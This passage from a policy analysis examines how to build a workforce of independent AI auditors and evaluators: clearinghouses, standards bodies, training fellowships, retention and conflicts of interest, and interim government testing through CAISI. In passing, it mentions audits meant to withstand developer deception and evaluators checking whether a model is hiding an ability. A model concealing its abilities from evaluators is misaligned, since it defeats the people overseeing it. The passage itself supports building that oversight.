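The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which Congress would set up a clearinghouse to accredit audit firms against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies to pay for audits. The clearinghouse would also assign an audit firm to each developer, so developers could no longer pick a friendly auditor or drop a strict one.

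The Gujarat results support this part of the plan, but the experiment changed payment, assignment and checking at once, so we can't tell how much assignment alone would achieve. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far more standardised than evaluating a model, and a neutral body could easily send a team without the right specialists. Only a handful of organisations can do frontier evaluations, and several of them already work with the largest labs, so the body might have little choice of whom to send.

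The fees are a weaker point, because companies would choose whether to join. The PCAOB has a reliable income because the law requires listed companies to pay. A developer that expected a bad report could decline to join, unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of whoever is in government. The federation cites recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened federal agencies' independence as a reason to have private auditors under government oversight. But if a new administration can replace nearly the whole board of the PCAOB, it could do the same to an AI clearinghouse, which would have even more power because it would assign the work.

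### AVERI's standards

AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded, wants to work out what audits should involve and leave others to conduct them. Brundage expects "dream teams" that combine staff from audit firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and perhaps an academic, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Such teams are a sensible answer to the shortage of people who have every skill an audit needs, but a regulator would need to judge the team as well as its members' certificates.

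AVERI doesn't sell audits, so it has no direct reason to write standards that favour a particular firm, but its funding is less clearly independent. By January it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Another donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own AI standards and could benefit if audits became common.

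Staffing this work is also fairly expensive. AVERI's target of $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, which is close to what METR offers an experienced evaluator. Some of the 14 might otherwise be doing evaluations.

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed reduce the risk that AVERI will set its standards too early. The levels mostly specify what an auditor must be able to see and how much deception the audit should withstand, so they would go out of date much later than a list of required tests.

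### Could the existing assurance profession do it?

Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, criticises the White House accord because it calls for outside assessments without specifying what independence requires. A company could, for example, assess a safety control it helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties and an independent review of each assessor's work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Desai points to a new scheme from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines an ordinary audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

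These requirements are reasonable, and the PCAOB's results show why the independent review matters. They would also suit Schellman, which already has accreditation and could spread the cost of keeping it over many clients, while a small group of capable researchers might not be able to afford the paperwork. Desai acknowledges that small AI developers might also find the assessments themselves too expensive. In *Going pro?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute argues for a profession that a few consultancies don't control.

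Brown, who has a similar commercial interest, argues that the profession's existing rules are good enough. An international standard, ISAE 3000, already covers who may give an independent opinion on something other than financial accounts, what evidence they need and how they should report it, but there is not yet agreement on the criteria. An auditor can't check a claim as vague as "the system is fair", but can check whether a hiring tool selects men and women at rates within a stated margin of each other.

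The EU's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of the largest online platforms, and the European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000. Brown reports that the big accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, and each firm had to invent its own criteria. In compliance audits of AI companies, auditors would probably also assess the safety framework competently but be less certain about the model.

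### Britain starts with individuals

In 2025, the British government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms as ways to raise quality. It decided to begin with individuals. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* explains that certifying processes can be slow and costly, particularly for small firms, and that standards may be too rigid for a field that changes so quickly. According to Wiggin (2025), the government also thought the market was too young for general requirements on firms.

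The law firm Burges Salmon notes that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, had not accredited any of the existing AI assurance certificates when the government published its plan. UKAS is now developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That standard covers a company's policies and risk procedures, so a developer could meet it in full and still release a dangerous model.

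In June 2026 a consortium led by BCS, the British computing society, began work on the individual route. In its first year it will write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs require, and determine what information auditors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Certification would come later and start with AI auditing. Starting slowly makes Britain less likely to settle on the wrong syllabus, but it also means the first AI audits elsewhere will take place before the scheme has certified anyone.

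## Training and recruiting evaluators now

People who want to work on the first AI audits can join a research fellowship, take a short technical course, get a job at a government institute that trains its own staff, or retrain at an accounting or security firm. The fellowships have far more applicants than places, and their supervisors are often people who could otherwise be doing evaluations.

### Fellowships and courses

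The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs one of the larger fellowships. Fellows spend three months in London or Washington on a supervised research project and attend seminars with people in the field. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI took 81 fellows that year (the director's introduction to the report gives 74), so fewer than one application in 200 succeeded. More than 3,700 people applied for another policy fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

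Both programmes mainly train people in policy. GovAI's researchers have studied how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. That research is useful to a compliance auditor, but a fellow can finish the programme without testing a model.

MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley, is more technical. It pairs fellows with experienced AI safety researchers, and some fellows work on evaluations. ARENA, in London, is a programming course with set exercises and a unit on designing and running evaluations of language models.

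| Programme | Length | Recent intake | Closest oversight job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowship | Three months | 81 in 2025; about 100 planned for 2026 | AI governance staff, regulators |
| GovAI research scholars | One year | 15 in 2025 | AI governance staff, regulators |
| GovAI policy course | Twelve weeks, part-time and remote | 16 people finished | AI governance staff |
| MATS | Ten to twelve weeks | Around 100 per cohort | Frontier evaluators, though many do other research |
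| ARENA | Four or five weeks | Around 30 per course | Junior frontier evaluators |

Donors pay for most of this. GovAI doesn't publish a cost per fellow, and the $11.9 million it spent in 2025 also covered research and a new London office.

### Would they have joined the field anyway?

About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. GovAI calculated this figure itself and doesn't say how many people it traced. Most of the others went into graduate study, temporary jobs or other fields, and GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field. The 60% may therefore exclude fellows who became technical evaluators.

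MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024. Of the 72 who replied (46%), 78% were doing AI safety research, some of them without an employer. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone else had left the field, to 90%, if everyone else had stayed. People with good news about their careers may have been more likely to reply.

Even a complete survey wouldn't show what the training achieved, because these programmes select people who already look likely to succeed. Suppose GovAI also followed the applicants who just missed a place, and found 40% of them in AI governance a year later. The fellowship would then have added about 16 people from an intake of 81, not the 49 that the 60% figure suggests. Some of those 16 might have taken jobs that other capable people would have filled. GovAI has just built its first full database of alumni careers, and adding the applicants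 who just missed a place would let it make this comparison.

The 18,000 applications suggest that plenty of people are willing to train, though many could be from people with no realistic chance of getting a place. Supervision is harder to expand. If each of 100 fellows gets four hours a week from an experienced researcher for 12 weeks, a cohort takes 4,800 hours of researchers' time, or about 30 person-months. In the staffing estimate for Massachusetts, a whole evaluation took 18 person-months. Supervising fellows may still be a good use of researchers' time, but the benefit comes after the first audits are due.

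Universities have more teachers, but few of them specialise in evaluating advanced AI systems. A doctorate in machine learning or computer security teaches many of the technical skills evaluators need, but it takes several years and may include no work on dangerous AI abilities.

### Learning at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams within about a year of its launch, mostly by hiring people who already had part of the expertise. Its testing method could also help newcomers learn. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of tests, with the more demanding ones reserved for models that raise concern.

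The lightest tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. In the middle tier, staff spend one to two weeks looking for better ways to draw out what the model can do, and read individual successes and failures. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include trials that compare people working with and without the model's help.

A trainee could run the automated tests under supervision and move up from there. The tiers separate work that follows a procedure from work that requires judgement, although AISI doesn't present them as a training scheme. AISI doesn't yet know how often its light tests miss something that deeper ones would find, so an experienced evaluator should probably decide when a model needs no further testing.

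Penetration testers would find part of the job familiar. AISI often tests models with capture-the-flag tasks, in which an AI agent must find a hidden "flag" on a target computer, and human hackers have competed at such puzzles for decades. But a dangerous model can seem harmless if it is set up badly, so testers would still need to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools or training it further on similar tasks.

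### The British roadmap and the accountants

The British government published its roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It identified four obstacles to a good market: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, auditors' limited access to information, and too little innovation. It promised a description of the skills that assurance work requires, clearer routes into the profession, and an £11 million fund for new methods.

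The BCS-led consortium is still working on the skills description, and a professional body is just an idea. Dan Howl of BCS suggested a "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance" at a conference in May 2025. BCS is itself a chartered institute and has some stake in the model, but an institute could at least discipline members who did bad work.

ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) reports a fuller discussion from the same conference. Cari Miller, who runs an American centre on AI governance, divided AI assurance into checking an organisation's policies, measuring how well a system performs, and tracing how data moves through it. Accountants and IT auditors already know how to check policies, but Miller said that measuring performance takes a data scientist. Miller had learned the subject from published standards, experts' talks and software companies' product demonstrations,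 because "There's no university course for this".

Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, thought that anyone who assures an AI system should have used one and helped to build one, which is more than most certificates on sale require. EY gives its staff that experience by letting them try AI on the firm's own systems before it offers the tools to clients. It also awards internal badges, from bronze to platinum, for further training.

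This seems a sensible way to train compliance auditors to tell when a developer's evidence doesn't support its claims. ICAEW gives no figures on how many people have completed EY's training or how well they audit afterwards. Building an office tool on top of someone else's model teaches very little about how to test whether the model is hiding an ability.

Firms will pay for such training only if clients reward it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules under the White House accord partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Miller thought insurers could have a similar effect by refusing to cover some risks unless the customer had its AI checked. That could create steady work for auditors of ordinary business systems, but it is less clear that any insurer would demand a months-long evaluation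 for catastrophic risk.

### Competition for the same people

According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), AI companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". They can also offer shares on top of a high salary. METR pays much more than AISI, but as a non-profit it has no shares to offer.

The training programmes supply both evaluation organisations and AI companies. GovAI's 2025 fellows went to AISI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people later move from one to the other. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to set up AISI, was working on international policy at Anthropic by late 2025. Others have gone the opposite way, including Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and later founded AVERI. Nobody seems to have published the share of evaluators who leave each year, or how many of them go to a company they used to assess.

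That share matters as much as the number of trainees. Suppose a country has 100 evaluators, trains 30 more each year and loses 25. It ends the year with 105, so most of the training has only replaced people who left. If the same percentages continue:

evaluators next year = evaluators now × (1 − share who leave) + newly trained

The total cannot exceed the number trained each year divided by the share who leave each year, which here is 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120.

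| | After one year | After five years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trained, 25% leave | 105 | 115 | 120 |
| 40 trained, 25% leave | 115 | 146 | 160 |
| 30 trained, 15% leave | 115 | 156 | 200 |

Adding ten trainees and preventing ten departures have the same effect in the first year, but retention has a larger effect after that. It also preserves experience. If an evaluator needs two years to learn to lead an audit, about 17 of the 30 trainees will stay that long if 25% leave each year, compared with 22 if 15% leave.

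Higher pay is the obvious remedy, but non-profits and governments are unlikely to match the companies for long. Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, are cheaper and let people spend a year in government without giving up their careers. GovAI has lent researchers to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD. Accounting firms and universities could lend staff to evaluators on similar terms. Secondments from AI companies are more awkward, because people who know they are going back could have reasons to go easy on their employer or hard on its rivals.

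Waiting periods address the risk that evaluators will soften findings about a company they hope to join. American law requires a waiting period for financial audits. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm in the past year.

Copying that rule exactly would be a mistake in a field with so few evaluators, because a developer could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring a member of its staff. It would be safer to make the staff member wait, with pay, before joining a company they had recently assessed. But a good engineer may refuse an evaluation job that closes off the best-paid employers for a year. A waiting period for people who come from the companies is much less of a burden, because someone who leaves one of six developers can start work on the other five at once.

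Neither rule covers personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. More cases like this will arise because the field is so small, and evaluators can handle them by disclosing the tie and assigning someone else.

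### Government first, outside bodies later

If the number of outside evaluators can't grow fast enough, the government could do part of the work until there are enough. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin in November that they were working on a bill along these lines. Jacobs said it would include a transition to a real system of independent verification organisations and, "in the meantime, have the government do some of that".

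Six days later, they released an outline with a Republican colleague, Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft of the bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. It contrasts the bill with two rivals that rely on independent verification organisations. The draft therefore appears to give government a larger role than Jacobs's earlier description suggested.

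One of the rivals is a revised FRONTIER Act. Unlike the original, it wouldn't override stronger state laws, so companies might need both state and federal audits. That would increase demand for auditors unless one audit could satisfy both requirements.

One reason to start with government is that so few companies need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. A government evaluator doesn't depend on a developer to hire it again. AISI claims that state bodies also have the advantage of being able to use secret intelligence to judge threats.

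Some of this work already happens. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026).

But CAISI is tiny. The Cato Institute describes another federal proposal that would raise its budget about tenfold, to $100 million a year. At $300,000 per person, half of that would pay for more than 160 people and leave the rest for computing. Hiring that many people would be harder than funding them. AISI gained about 100 technical staff in its first two and a half years, or about 60 every 18 months. If CAISI matched that pace, it could hire the 39 evaluators in the Massachusetts example within 18 months, although testing every internal deployment would require more people.

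Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the bill passed in early 2027, its main duties wouldn't begin until the second half of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay would help with recruitment, though, provided Congress pays for the hiring at the start of the 18 months.

The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model, but the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. This requirement would work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If developers instead had to wait for CAISI to finish, a shortage of evaluators would delay every release and put CAISI under pressure to rush.

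Political control is another risk. Irwin found that most people working on independent verification in the United States expect bureaucracy and politics to hinder a government programme. The hiring freeze that stranded cybersecurity scholars in 2025 is a good reason to take their concern seriously. An administration could also tell CAISI to treat a favoured company leniently.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of funding CAISI to run the tests, on the grounds that adequate tests don't exist yet. The lack of adequate tests is a reason for several groups to try different methods, but CAISI could be one of them.

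The temporary arrangement might also prevent the permanent one from developing. If CAISI hired 40 experienced evaluators, it would take about a fifth of the roughly 200 people who now do this work outside the AI companies. Private organisations would have little reason to train replacements while the government did the evaluations for free and nobody knew when it would stop. CAISI could also end up deciding whether to license the organisations meant to take over its work, as it would under the proposal Cato describes.

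The bill could reduce these risks by having CAISI train its successors. Outside teams could repeat some of CAISI's evaluations with the same access to the model, and the two sides could compare results after both had finished independently. AISI and CAISI have already begun joint testing, so the method isn't new. CAISI could hand over one type of evaluation at a time, once two or three outside organisations had shown they could do it, and keep those that depend on classified information. Repeating evaluations would take more staff time at first, because two teams would do the same work.
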